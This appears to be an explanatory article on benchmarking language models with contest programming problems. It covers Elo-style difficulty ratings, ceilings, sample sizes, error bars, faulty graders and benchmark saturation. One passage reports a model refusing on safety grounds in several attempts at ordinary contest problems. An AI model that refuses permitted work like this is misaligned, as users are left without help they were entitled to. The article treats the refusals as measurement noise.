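# Difficulty ceilings and small samples in competitive-programming tests of reasoning models

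## How contest problems are used to test language models

In competitive programming, contestants write short programs to solve a set of written problems in a limited time. Each problem has input limits, time limits and tests, and a computer marks the programs. AI researchers use these problems to test language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which can write both code and prose.

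Much of the recent interest concerns reasoning models, which are language models trained to write a long chain of working before they answer. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes the company's 2024 model o1 as the first large reasoning model. OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to good attempts. Contest problems suit both this kind of training and testing because a computer can immediately check whether an attempt worked.

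### From a statement to an accepted program

*Two Sum* is an easy problem from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews. The solver gets a list of whole numbers and a target, and must return the positions, counted from zero, of the two numbers that add up to the target. For the list 2, 7, 11, 15 and the target 9, the answer is positions 0 and 1. The list holds between 2 and 10,000 numbers, and exactly one answer exists. A number may not pair with itself, so for the list 3, 2, 4 and the target 6, the answer is positions 1 and 2, not position 0 twice.

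The obvious program tries every pair. With 10,000 numbers there are 49,995,000 pairs, which is where AlgoMaster's *Two Sum*, a lesson on the problem, gets its figure of about 50 million comparisons. In Python that takes a few seconds, too long for many contests. A better program goes through the list once and keeps a table of the numbers it has already passed:

```
def twoSum(nums, target):
    seen = {}
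    for i, x in enumerate(nums):
        if target - x in seen:
            return [seen[target - x], i]
        seen[x] = i
```

On the list 3, 2, 4, the program reaches 3 and looks for an earlier 3, which does not exist. At 2 it looks for an earlier 4, which is also missing. At 4 it looks for an earlier 2, finds it at position 1, and returns 1 and 2. The longest list takes 10,000 look-ups. A program that stored each number before looking for its partner would match the 3 with itself and return 0 and 0.

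The solver submits a program, and the site runs it on hidden inputs and compares the results with the expected outputs. The site accepts the program if every output is correct and arrives in time. One failure is normally enough for a rejection, even if the idea behind the program is good.

Language models are tested the same way. Vals AI, a company that benchmarks models, describes the procedure for LiveCodeBench, a collection of problems from three contest sites. The model receives the problem statement with sample inputs and outputs and writes a Python program. It passes or fails based on hidden tests, so nobody has to read the code.

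The verdict is therefore only as reliable as the tests. Xia, Shen and colleagues (2025) had a language model write test inputs for *LeetCodeDataset*, their collection of LeetCode problems, then ran a solution that LeetCode had already accepted to get the correct outputs. They produced an average of more than 100 tests per problem, but warn that wrong programs may still pass because the set lacks extremely complex inputs. They also built no tests specifically to catch slow programs, so the pair-by-pair version of *Two Sum* might well pass. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the official test sets of major contests, which experienced testers had already checked against buggy and inefficient programs.

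### Where the problems come from

LeetCode had about 3,500 problems in March 2025 and adds roughly 350 a year. It labels each one Easy, Medium or Hard. Easy problems test basic syntax and simple data structures, Medium ones require classical algorithms, and Hard ones combine several algorithms or require mathematical insight. About half of the problems that Xia and colleagues collected are Medium. The site also runs contests, but its main audience is people preparing for job interviews.

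AtCoder, in Japan, and Codeforces, founded by the Russian programmer Mikhail Mirzayanov, are sites devoted to programming contests, and both give contestants a rating that changes with their results. AtCoder (2026) holds a 100-minute contest for beginners almost every week, with 8,000 to 11,000 participants, and a three-hour contest for the world's best programmers several times a year. It typically allows a program two seconds and 256 megabytes of memory, which is too little for a naive method. Codeforces holds rounds of about two hours roughly every week and groups contestants into divisions by rating.

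The championships are a level above these. Under the IOI's *International Olympiad in Informatics Regulations* (2024), contestants come from secondary schools, are no older than twenty, and compete individually over two days, with up to four from each country. Each IOI problem is divided into subtasks that carry points, so contestants can earn partial credit. The 2024 contest had six problems worth 600 points in all. In the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), university teams of three share one computer for five hours and face ten or more problems. Teams are ranked by the number of problems solved and then by time, with twenty penalty minutes for each rejected program on a problem they eventually solve.

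A researcher choosing among these sources trades quantity against difficulty. LeetCode offers thousands of problems, but Zheng and colleagues left it out of their set because its problems are easier and more likely to be contaminated, meaning that they or their solutions appear in a model's training data. An olympiad offers only six problems, but they are very hard.

### What a difficulty rating means

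Codeforces has a finer scale than three labels. Its ratings for people generalise Elo, the system chess players use, in which the difference between two ratings determines the chance that one player beats the other. The site's founder, writing as MikeMirzayanov in *Open Codeforces Rating System* (2015), put that chance at about 0.75 for a lead of 200 points and about 0.9 for a lead of 400.

In 2018 Codeforces put problems on the same scale, as if each were an opponent. A contestant whose rating equals the problem's has a 0.5 chance of solving it in a typical round. In general,

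P(solve) = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − r)/400)),

where d is the problem's difficulty rating and r the solver's rating. For a solver 400 points above the problem the exponent is −1, so the chance is 1/1.1, or 91%.

| Solver's rating minus problem's rating | Chance of solving |
|---|---|
| +400 | 91% |
| +200 | 76% |
| 0 | 50% |
| −200 | 24% |
| −400 | 9% |
| −800 | 1% |

Zheng and colleagues use the scale to define their own labels: Easy is up to 2,000, Medium is above 2,000 and up to 3,000, and Hard is above 3,000. These are unrelated to LeetCode's labels of the same names. A contestant rated 1,800, a good amateur, would fail an Easy problem rated 2,000 about three times in four.

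To rate a model, researchers run it through past contests under the original limits and compare its results with those of the human field. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* did so with Codeforces rounds from December 2023 and 2024. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, was rated 808, o1 was rated 1,673, and an early version of its successor o3 was rated 2,724. Under the formula, their chances of solving a problem rated 2,000 are 0.1%, 13% and 98%, respectively. These figures date from February 2025 and are now out of date, but they show that a rating is useful because it predicts results on problems the model never attempted.

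The prediction deserves some caution, because a problem's rating depends on who took part in the round and how they did. In *Setting problem difficulties*, the Codeforces user tem_shett (2020) pointed to a problem rated 2,600 at the end of a Division 3 round. Those rounds are for people rated below 1,600, so the problem's rating rests largely on contestants rated more than 1,000 points below it. Under the original announcement, another user complained that a problem rated 2,500 should have been closer to 1,500, because contestants had been too lazy to read its long statement. A long statement does not deter a language model, so that problem might be much easier for one than its rating suggests.

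Two problems with the same rating can also differ in discrimination, which is how well a problem separates stronger from weaker solvers. The formula assumes that the chance of success rises at the same rate for every problem as the solver's rating increases. Writing on Codeforces in 2026, greateric proposed a second number for each problem because some are "hit or miss" and others "standard". On a hit-or-miss problem, the chance of success rises more slowly, so a success is weaker evidence of strength.

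A single rating describes models less accurately than people. Zheng and colleagues found that human contestants perform fairly evenly across topics, while models do not. The best model in their test, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, was rated 2,116 overall but only around 1,500 on interactive problems, where the program exchanges messages with the judge while it runs.

### Attempts and tools

The most common score for a model is pass@1, the share of problems it solves when given one attempt at each. Xia and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, on 256 LeetCode problems, and it solved 167, a pass@1 of 65.23%. Some researchers also report pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeds.

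How much extra attempts raise a model's score depends on how its successes are spread across problems, which pass@1 does not show. If a model with a pass@1 of 50% has an even chance on every problem, it will solve about 99.9% of the set with ten independent attempts at each. If it always solves one half and never the other, its score stays at 50%. Real models fall somewhere between. Zheng and colleagues found that repeated attempts raised overall scores substantially, but the models of mid-2025 still struggled with the Hard tier.

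In a real contest a solver must also choose which attempts to submit. OpenAI entered a specially trained version of o1 in the 2024 IOI, where each contestant may submit 50 programs per problem. The system generated 10,000 candidates for each problem and picked 50, partly by running them on tests it had written. It scored 213 points, in the middle of the table, while 50 candidates picked at random would have averaged 156. When the researchers later raised the limit to 10,000 submissions, which no human contestant was allowed, the score on the same six problems rose to 362, just above the threshold for a gold medal.

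Tools make it even less clear what counts as one attempt. A model without tools has to get the program right without ever running it. With a code-running tool, it can compile a draft, test it on examples and fix it, all within one attempt. OpenAI's researchers saw o3 write a slow brute-force program, which is easy to get right, and compare its outputs with those of its fast program. Human contestants check their work the same way, so allowing this seems reasonably fair when comparing models with people. Web search is harder to defend, because solutions to past contests are online.

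Zheng and colleagues tested their models without tools. Reports at the time gave o3 and o4-mini-high ratings above 2,700 when they had a terminal and a search engine, while o4-mini-high reached 2,116 without tools. The problems also differed, so the tools do not account for the whole gap. Scores are hard to compare unless they are reported with the tools and number of attempts used.

### What researchers hope to learn

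Researchers test language models on contest problems mainly because the answers can be graded objectively. A program either passes its tests or fails them, whereas an essay needs a judge, and judges disagree. Human results are also available for comparison, because thousands of people have already tried the same problems under the same limits. New problems keep appearing, so researchers can test a model on ones published after its training data ends, which reduces the risk of contamination.

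Researchers use contest problems to measure reasoning, meaning whether a model can find a method that the statement does not name and carry it out without error. Some problems test this better than others. Zheng and colleagues asked olympiad medallists to sort the problems in their test set by what makes them hard. One problem, counting the mismatches between a short string of zeros and ones and each stretch of a longer string, is straightforward for anyone who knows the fast Fourier transform, a standard technique. Another is a game in which two players repaint coloured cells. The solver has to work out small cases and notice that, past a certain size, the values repeat every 34 cells. The program is then about twenty lines long. The models of mid-2025 did clearly better on problems that reward knowledge than on those that depend on noticing a pattern or other key fact. Solving a problem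 of the first kind may show little more than a good memory for techniques.

Researchers also hope that skill at contests carries over to ordinary software work. OpenAI's team tested this on 65 project-style tasks from the company HackerRank, where o1 beat its preview version by 3.03 percentage points, or about two tasks. They found much stronger evidence on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repairs to real software, where o3 scored 22.8 points higher than o1.

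The value of any such score therefore depends on whether the test still separates strong models and whether it has enough problems to support the claims based on it. Vals AI found in 2025 that the models it tested were already near-perfect on LiveCodeBench's easy problems, so those problems do little to rank them. Xia and colleagues found that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 each solved 91 of the 256 problems in their trial. They add that GPT-4o was slightly better on the easy problems and DeepSeek-V3 on the hard ones, but the differences were only two of the 54 easy problems and three of the 86 hard ones.

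## What a ceiling and a small sample do to a score

Two models that solve nearly every problem in a test can still be far apart in skill. Under the Codeforces rating formula, a solver rated 2,800 would beat one rated 2,400 about ten times in eleven. On a problem rated 1,300, the stronger solver has a 99.98% chance of success and the weaker one 99.82%. On a problem rated 2,600, their chances are 76% and 24%.

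### Why easy problems stop separating strong solvers

Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of announcing a difference that does not exist, and want an 80% chance of detecting one that does. Statisticians call that 80% the power of the test. For two solvers with success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of problems a researcher needs is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 and 0.84 are the bell-curve values for 5% and 80%. For problems rated 1,300, the bracket is 0.00195 and the gap is 0.0016, so n is about 6,000. For problems rated 2,600, the bracket is 0.365 and the gap is 0.52, so n is 11.

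| Problem's rating | Solver rated 2,400 | Solver rated 2,800 | Problems for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,300 | 99.82% | 99.98% | 6,000 |
| 1,700 | 98.3% | 99.8% | 600 |
| 2,100 | 85% | 98.3% | 64 |
| 2,600 | 24% | 76% | 11 |
| 3,100 | 1.7% | 15% | 64 |
| 3,500 | 0.2% | 1.7% | 600 |

The top rows show a ceiling, the region near the highest attainable score where a better solver can no longer score noticeably higher. The bottom rows show a floor, where both solvers fail nearly everything. Weak models hit the floor fairly often. *ELABORATION* (2025), a benchmark of people and models programming together, reports an average pass@1 of 3.4% on hard problems that the models had not seen before.

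On 6,000 problems rated 1,300, the weaker solver would fail about 11 and the stronger about one. All the evidence that they differ comes from those dozen failures. When one solver fails ten times as often as the other, the number of problems needed to tell them apart, n, is about 11 divided by the weaker solver's failure rate. The test therefore has to double in size each time a new generation of models halves its failure rate.

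These calculations assume that solvers follow the Elo curve, which even people may not do. A commenter under the Codeforces announcement of problem ratings found the predicted chances too extreme, since contestants get only partial feedback on their programs during a round. greateric expects most problems to separate contestants less sharply than the formula predicts. If the curve were half as steep, the two solvers' chances on the problem rated 2,600 would be 36% and 64%, and the number of problems would rise from 11 to 46. A rating can also be wrong. In tem_shett's Division 3 example, visitors rated 2,600 finished the whole round in about an hour.

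Each model departs from the curve differently. *Where Do Large Language Models Fail on Competitive Programming?* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 47% of hard graph problems but 20% of hard dynamic-programming problems, so problems in the same difficulty tier may not be equally hard for a given model. However, the percentages look like 7 out of 15 and 3 out of 15, and a gap that size could easily be luck. Models also fail for reasons unrelated to difficulty. In *GVS5H*, Gao, Khosrowshahi and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Fable 5 five times through 100 hard contest problems, and it refused on safety grounds in 6 of the 500 attempts. That 1.2% refusal rate is several times the failure rate that the formula gives a 2,400-rated solver on an easy problem. On easy problems, then, a ranking of strong models may mostly reflect refusals and slips.

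*PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 99 LeetCode problems, 33 at each of the site's three difficulty levels, in seven programming languages. Eleven of the models had at least 90% of their programs accepted at every level, including Hard, and each of those eleven solved every problem in at least one language. With scores this close to the ceiling, pass rates could hardly rank these models, but running time still could. Correct programs from the slowest model took 1.6 times as long to run as those from the fastest.

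### The chance error in a score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary population of similar questions. The score then estimates how the model would do on the whole population, and its standard error is the typical size of the error due to the draw. For problems marked pass or fail it is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

DeepSeek-R1's score of 65% on 256 LeetCode problems has a standard error of 3.0 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 59% to 71%.

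The standard error shrinks near the ceiling, to 1.4 points for a score of 95% on the same 256 problems, but the gaps between models shrink faster. The standard error of a difference between two separate scores is √(SE_A² + SE_B²). If two models truly solve 95% and 97% of such problems, the standard error of the difference on a 256-problem test is 1.7 points, nearly as large as the gap itself, and the gap would be detected only about one time in five. Detecting it with 80% power would take 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.0291)/0.02², or about 1,500 problems, by the formula for n.

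At a score of exactly 100%, the standard error comes out as zero, which can't be right. A model with a true success rate of 91% would solve all 33 problems in a set about once in 22 tries, so a perfect score on a set that small doesn't rule out a failure rate of 9%.

Leaderboards add to the problem because readers compare many models at once. Thirteen models form 78 pairs, and at the usual 5% threshold about four would look different even if all the models were equal. Rua and colleagues use Holm's correction, which sets a stricter threshold when there are more comparisons. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, applies it to every pair and computes how many questions a test needs to detect a given gap.

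Published standard errors may also be too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 finding by Messing that standard errors from typical testing pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. Since the number of problems needed grows with the square of the standard error, researchers who relied on these figures would underestimate that number by a factor of roughly three to six.

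### Comparing two models on the same problems

The 1,500 figure applies to scores from different problem sets. Usually, though, both models attempt the same problems, and some problems are harder for all models. A paired comparison accounts for this by counting only the problems that exactly one of the two models solves. If A alone solves b problems and B alone solves c, the scores differ by (b − c)/n, and the researcher tests whether the split between b and c could plausibly come from tossing a fair coin b + c times.

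If D is the share of problems that exactly one model solves and δ is the gap between the scores, then n = 7.85 × (D − δ²)/δ². Everything depends on how much the two models' failures overlap. For 95% against 97%:

| Only the weaker model solves | Only the stronger model solves | Problems for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 2.85% (failures unrelated) | 4.85% | 1,500 |
| 1% | 3% | 780 |
| 0% (weaker model never wins) | 2% | 385 |

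So pairing can cut the requirement to about a quarter at best. Even if one model wins every disputed problem, it needs at least six of them to pass the coin-toss test at a two-sided 5% threshold, because five heads in a row is not rare enough.

Pairing requires no extra testing, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends it in general. But it helps only to the extent that the same problems are hard for both models, and near the ceiling that may not be true. In the 99-problem LeetCode test, a model failed a problem in some languages but passed it in others in 133 cases, and failed it in all seven languages in 6. Some of the 133 were probably coding mistakes or timeouts specific to one language. Still, if most failures near the ceiling are slips on problems the model can otherwise solve, two models' failures will hardly overlap, and the top row of the table is the realistic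 one.

Pairing helps more on harder problems. Gao and colleagues tested a method in which fresh copies of one model split up a problem and share notes. With it, a cheap model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, scored 93.0% on the 100 hard problems, against 90.4% for Claude Fable 5 working alone. Their published figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 points for the paired difference and about 3.7 without pairing, so an unpaired comparison would need roughly five times as many problems to be as precise. Even with pairing, the gap of 2.6 points is only 1.6 standard errors, and they found no significant difference between the two.

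Miller suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions, calculating that 969 are enough to detect a three-point gap. The calculation contains an error. It assumes scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.5 between the models, so the variance of the difference should be 1/12, not 1/9, which lowers the answer to 727. It also ignores randomness in the answers. A contest problem yields only a pass or a fail, and with one attempt at each problem, the same assumptions about spread and correlation give about 3,600. A test of 1,000 contest problems is therefore too small when scores lie in the middle of the range.

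### Why repeated runs do not add problems

A model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next, so researchers often run the whole test several times and average the scores. Averaging reduces the noise from randomness in the model's answers, but the score still depends on which problems are in the test, and a different set would have given a different score.

Miller works out the case where difficulty is spread evenly, so that the model's chance of solving a problem is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Answer noise then makes up two thirds of the variance. Two runs remove a third of the total variance, four remove half, and no number of runs can remove more than two thirds. On 198 problems, with the 1/12 from above, the smallest reliably detectable gap falls from about 13 points with one run to 7 with ten, and infinitely many runs would bring it only to 6.

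Gao and colleagues report Fable 5's score as 90.4 ± 1.4. That interval covers only the variation between five runs on the same 100 problems. Including the variation from the choice of problems widens it to about ± 5.4. If they had treated the five runs as their sample, the 2.6-point gap between the two systems would have looked convincing, at 3.9 standard errors. They instead tested the gap across the 100 problems, which is the right way to support a claim about hard contest problems in general.

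Running the same problems in several languages has a similar effect. Rua and colleagues have 231 results per model at the Hard level from only 33 problems. When they compared the speed of correct programs, counting each problem-language combination as a separate observation gave 53 significant differences among the 78 pairs of models, while resampling whole problems gave 42.

Pass@k keeps the best of several runs, which raises the score instead of making it more stable. *Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025) counted a championship problem as solved if any of five responses solved it. It found that some models had medal-level olympiad scores but fairly low pass@1, so the two measures can give quite different impressions of the same model.

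### When faulty tests lower the ceiling

So far the highest attainable score has been 100%. Faulty hidden tests can put it lower. Suppose the tests reject a share u of correct programs and accept a share v of wrong ones. A model whose true success rate is p will then score

p(1 − u) + (1 − p)v.

A perfect model scores 1 − u, a useless one scores v, and the gap between any two models shrinks to 1 − u − v times its true size.

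*CodeContests+* (2025) checked the tests in CodeContests, an archive of contest problems, by running programs already known to be right or wrong through them. It measured how often the tests rejected correct programs and accepted wrong ones, and found many incorrect test cases. *CodeHacker* (2026) ran a similar check on 2,000 problems. The CodeContests tests accepted about 99% of correct programs on problems with one right output, but only about 85% on problems where many outputs are valid and a special checker has to judge them. In both groups, the tests also accepted more than a fifth of the wrong programs. On problems that need a special checker, a perfect solver would therefore score about 85%, and a true gap of two points would shrink to 1.2.

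Too few test cases inflate a model's score. As *OJBench* (2025) added test cases, the scores of all models fell, including strong reasoning models such as o4-mini, because some of the programs that had passed were wrong.

Gao and colleagues found two faults in the LiveCodeBench grader while reading through their models' failures. Four of their 100 problems have more than one valid answer, but the grader compared each output with a single stored answer. In the grader, one common way of reading a line of input also returned the first line every time, so a correct program that used it was likely to fail. Of the 5,425 outputs that contained code, 371 read input this way, and the grader marked 86% of those wrong, against 18% of the rest.

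Fable 5 never reads input that way, but GPT-5.6-Terra often does. After both corrections, Fable 5's score rose from 87.4% to 90.4% and Terra's from 69.8% to 80.8%. The grader had caused nearly half of the gap between them, which fell from 17.6 points to 9.6.

The two faults call for different remedies. If a fault makes every model fail the same 4% of problems, a researcher comparing separate scores of 95% and 97% needs about 3,070 problems instead of 1,500. A paired comparison needs only about 1,570, because the faulty problems cancel out. The input fault biased the scores by penalising some models for their coding style, so adding problems would only have made the wrong gap look more certain.

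### A saturation index for 60 benchmarks

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 text benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and score near the highest level the benchmark allows. If the top models are indistinguishable but don't score near that level, the benchmark is stagnant, and it may separate the top models again when better ones arrive.

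Their index takes the best score s₁ and the fifth-best s₅ and computes

R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE, and index = exp(−R²),

where SE is the standard error of the difference. An index near 1 means that the five leaders are packed within the noise. The label "high" starts at 0.7, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.6 standard errors, and "very high" starts at 0.9. In the standard error they replace the number of questions n with n^0.5, so a test of 1,000 questions counts as about 32. Their reason is that benchmark sizes run from a few dozen to several hundred thousand, and with plain n the largest sets would hardly ever register as saturated.

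By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks have high or very high saturation. Older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tend to be more saturated. Benchmarks with private test sets were no less saturated than public ones, but expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age.

The choice of n^0.5 matters a great deal. Akhtar and colleagues report that with plain n the ranking of benchmarks stays similar (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of the benchmarks keep the same label. They describe most of the changes as moves to a neighbouring label. The benchmark of most interest here moves much further. They list five examples with enough detail to redo the sum, and for three of them it comes out as follows:

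| Benchmark | Questions | Published index | Index with plain n |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 0.77 | 0.0002 |

LiveCodeBench is the only programming-contest benchmark among the 60. (HumanEval, also on the list, consists of short functions to complete, and the study's references for LiveCodeBench mix it with its harder successor, LiveCodeBench Pro.) Its first and fifth models are 3.9 points apart, which is 2.9 ordinary standard errors. That is a fairly clear difference, and it changes the saturation label from "high" to "very low". The 2.9 probably overstates the difference somewhat, since some models at the top of a long leaderboard were lucky. But treating 1,000 problems as if they were 32 has no basis in sampling theory, and it would be wrong to call LiveCodeBench saturated on this evidence.

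The index also leaves out half of the definition, because it takes the best observed score as the ceiling. The leading model is therefore always at the ceiling, whatever its score. LiveBench has an index of 0.99 although its best models score about 79%, which Akhtar and colleagues describe as stagnation. The 29 benchmarks therefore include cases of stagnation as well as true ceilings.

Their other findings vary in strength. Larger tests have smaller standard errors and so get a lower index for the same gap, which means the formula itself partly creates the link between size and saturation. Average saturation rises only from 0.51 for the newest benchmarks to 0.60 for the oldest. This trend is not statistically significant on its own, but age was among the most consistent predictors when they analysed all the factors together. The result on private test sets rests on four benchmarks, far too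 few to show that keeping tests private does not help.

### The case for small tests

A small test can be good if its problems are of the right difficulty. In the table at the start of this section, 11 such problems measure ability as precisely as 6,000 easy ones. Item response theory, which examiners developed for school and aptitude tests, provides a method for applying this idea. It gives each question a difficulty and a discrimination, which is how steeply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. The Codeforces formula assumes that discrimination is the same for every problem.

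The information a problem gives about a solver is proportional to the square of the problem's discrimination times P(1 − P), where P is the solver's chance of success. It peaks when P is one half. For a solver rated 2,600, a problem rated 2,600 gives about 445 times as much information as one rated 1,300. The standard error of the solver's rating would be about 35 points after a hundred well-matched problems, but about 730 points after a hundred problems rated 1,300.

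*tinyBenchmarks* (2024) applied the idea to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of about 14,000 questions. It used earlier models' results to choose 100 questions and predict how newer models would score on the whole exam. The best method came within 1.9 points on average. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) applies the same theory to language-model testing more widely, and *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) chooses questions to suit each model's estimated ability.

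These methods save money for anyone who would otherwise pay for thousands of long model runs, but their assumptions fit contest problems poorly. The difficulty figures usually come from many earlier models that have already taken the full test, and a new model has to fail in the same pattern as they did. The methods also assume that a single number can roughly describe a model's ability, which is doubtful because Zheng and colleagues found uneven results across topics. Finally, the collection must contain problems near the new model's level, and these are missing at a ceiling.

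An average error of two points is also as large as the gap between 95% and 97%. A small test like this can place a model roughly on a wide scale with little testing, but it would be a poor way to tell which of two leading models is better. Each question carries more weight too, so if one of the 100 has leaked into a model's training data, the plain score can rise by a full point.

### Three senses of generalisation

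People who report a contest score usually want to claim something about problems outside the test. The most modest claim is that the model would do as well on more problems of the same kind. The standard error covers only this claim, and only if the test problems are roughly a random sample. Gao and colleagues took the 100 most recent problems in LiveCodeBench's hard group, 27 of them in LeetCode's format. Choosing the newest problems was a sensible way to limit contamination, but it means the error bars apply only to recent problems of that mix and not to, say, olympiad problems.

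A stronger claim is that the model would do as well on problems released later. Contamination matters for this claim, and a standard error computed on old problems does not account for it. In *ELABORATION*, restricting the test to uncontaminated problems lowered scores by an average of 9.3%. Such a drop is hard to measure because the old and new problems differ, so results can't be paired, and detecting a fall from 60% to about 51% with 80% power takes about 445 problems in each set. The new problems might also be harder, which would lower the score even of a model that had memorised nothing. Testing models with different training cutoffs on problems from the same time window avoids part of this difficulty, because the problems are identical and the results can be paired.

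Contest scores provide no evidence for the most ambitious claim, that skill at contests carries over to other tasks, however many problems there are. Researchers have to test the other task directly, and that test has its own standard error. On the 65 HackerRank tasks that OpenAI used, the standard error of an unpaired difference is about seven to nine points if the scores lie between 60% and 80%, so o1's three-point gain over its preview version is almost no evidence of improvement. The much larger gain from o1 to o3 on SWE-bench Verified is more than seven standard errors, too large to be chance, but it is evidence about only one kind of software work. A wider claim about programming would need results from many kinds of task.

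## 2021 to 2024: from large archives to fresh problems

In 2021 language models solved so few contest problems that even a test with thousands of problems could hardly rank the models. Models improved quickly over the next three years, but researchers found that some of the high scores came from problems the models had seen in training. To avoid this, researchers tested on newer problems, but these are scarce, so the tests became smaller.

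### Large archives and scores near zero

*Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2021) presents APPS, an archive of 10,000 problems from Codeforces, AtCoder, Kattis and other sites, with 131,777 tests and 232,421 solutions written by people. Half of the problems are for training and half for testing. The test half has 1,000 introductory problems, such as counting the vowels in a string, 3,000 at job-interview level, and 1,000 from competitions.

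The published percentages translate into these numbers of problems solved:

| Model | Introductory (1,000) | Interview (3,000) | Competition (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, small | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-2, large | 13 | 21 | 0 |
| GPT-Neo | 39 | 17 | 0 |
| GPT-3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

GPT-3 was by far the largest of the four models, but it was the only one that had not been fine-tuned on the training half. All four scored zero on the thousand competition-level problems, so those problems gave no information about which model was best. The larger GPT-2 solved 21 interview problems and GPT-Neo solved 17, a difference well within chance. GPT-Neo was clearly ahead only on the introductory problems, and some of that lead may be due to contamination. Hendrycks and colleagues had removed likely copies of common exercises from the code they used to train GPT-2, but nobody had cleaned GPT-Neo's training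 data in this way.

They also reported the share of tests that each model's programs passed. GPT-Neo passed 6.5% of the tests on competition problems without solving any of the problems. Some of those passes may reflect guessing, because a program that always prints NO will pass some of the tests on a yes-or-no problem.

Problems had 21 tests on average, but 890 of the 5,000 test problems had only two and another 765 had three. Hendrycks and colleagues read every GPT-Neo program that passed on these problems. Of the 12 that passed on two-test problems, 8 were wrong, and of the 6 that passed on three-test problems, 1 was wrong. They divided the 8 by the number of two-test problems that GPT-Neo had not correctly solved, got 0.9%, and concluded that the tests added little noise.

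That conclusion doesn't hold when almost every program is wrong, because even a small share of wrong programs passing by luck can outnumber the correct ones. It would be fair for a model that solves half the problems. GPT-Neo truly solved 4 of the 890 two-test problems (0.45%) but was credited with 12 (1.35%).

Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, measured the same weakness as the share of accepted programs that were wrong. They read accepted programs for 50 APPS problems and found that 60% were wrong. This is consistent with the 0.9%, which has a different denominator. By their measure, 50% of the 18 programs that Hendrycks and colleagues read were wrong.

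### CodeContests and its tests

Li and colleagues built an archive called CodeContests to train and test AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for solving contest problems. The archive has 13,328 training problems, 117 validation problems for choosing between versions of the system, and 165 test problems. The validation and test problems all come from Codeforces.

Codeforces displays shortened versions of tests longer than about 400 characters, so the archive lacked many of the hardest tests. Li and colleagues made new ones by altering existing inputs, for example by adding one to a number or swapping two letters. They ran 30 correct human programs on each altered input and kept it only if all 30 gave the same output. They aimed for 200 extra tests per problem and dropped problems with too few tests from the validation and test sets. The share of accepted programs that were wrong fell from 62% to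 4%.

The 4% is 2 programs out of 50, so the true share could be from about 0.5% to 14%. Another 42% of the accepted programs were correct but too slow for the original time limit, so the tests were much better at catching wrong answers than inefficient methods.

Some problems also have more than one right answer. One Codeforces problem asks for four rows of four symbols, each a plus or a star, in which any two rows agree in exactly two places. The rows of a correct answer can be put in any of 24 orders and still be correct. A grader that compares the output with a single stored answer will reject 23 of them.

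Li and colleagues used the human solutions to estimate how many problems had several valid outputs. They assumed a problem did if correct programs gave at least five different outputs on one test, or if at least two outputs each came from several programs. About a quarter of the 117 validation problems, roughly 29, met this condition. They graded answers to these problems against the most common human output and warned that this could underestimate a model's ability. The quarter is a rule-of-thumb estimate from this small sample, though other researchers have since quoted it as a fact about the whole archive.

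AlphaCode solved 34.2% of the validation problems, but only by generating a million programs for each problem and submitting the ten most promising. Fewer than 1% of its programs passed even the examples in the problem statement, so its pass@1 would have been below 1%. Li and colleagues tested it on ten Codeforces contests from December 2021 after they had ended, and estimated its rating at 1,238.

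The small validation set slightly misled the researchers when they chose between their largest model alone and a mixture of two models. The mixture scored 35.5% on the validation problems and the largest model 34.2%, a gap of about one and a half problems out of 117. They used the mixture in the Codeforces contests, but later found that on the 165 test problems it was no better than the largest model alone, and perhaps slightly worse.

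In 2023 Rongao Li and colleagues released TACO, a still larger archive with about 25,400 training problems and 1,000 test problems. It also had extra generated tests.

Testing a model on a full archive takes a lot of computation, so many researchers used a sample. *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023) used 500 of the 5,000 APPS test problems. *Self-Explained Keywords Empower Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) used 300, of which 60 were at competition level. A model that solves 3% of competition problems has about a one-in-six chance of solving none of those 60. *ARIADNE* (2026) still reports results on APPS and CodeContests, along with CodeContests+, which replaces the original CodeContests tests with better ones.

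### HumanEval fills up

HumanEval, by contrast, was too easy. OpenAI published it in 2021 with 164 short Python functions to complete, each with a description and about eight tests. GPT-Neo solved 6.4% of HumanEval, compared with 1.1% of APPS, so even weak models scored clearly above zero.

By 2024 HumanEval was too easy to separate strong models. In *LiveCodeBench*, Jain, Han and colleagues (2024) compared models on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, and on contest problems they had collected. DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter coding model trailed GPT-4-Turbo by 4.3 points, or seven problems, on HumanEval+. If both models scored around 85%, the standard error of the difference would be about four points, so the gap could easily be chance. On 349 contest problems the gap was 16.2 points, or nearly five standard errors.

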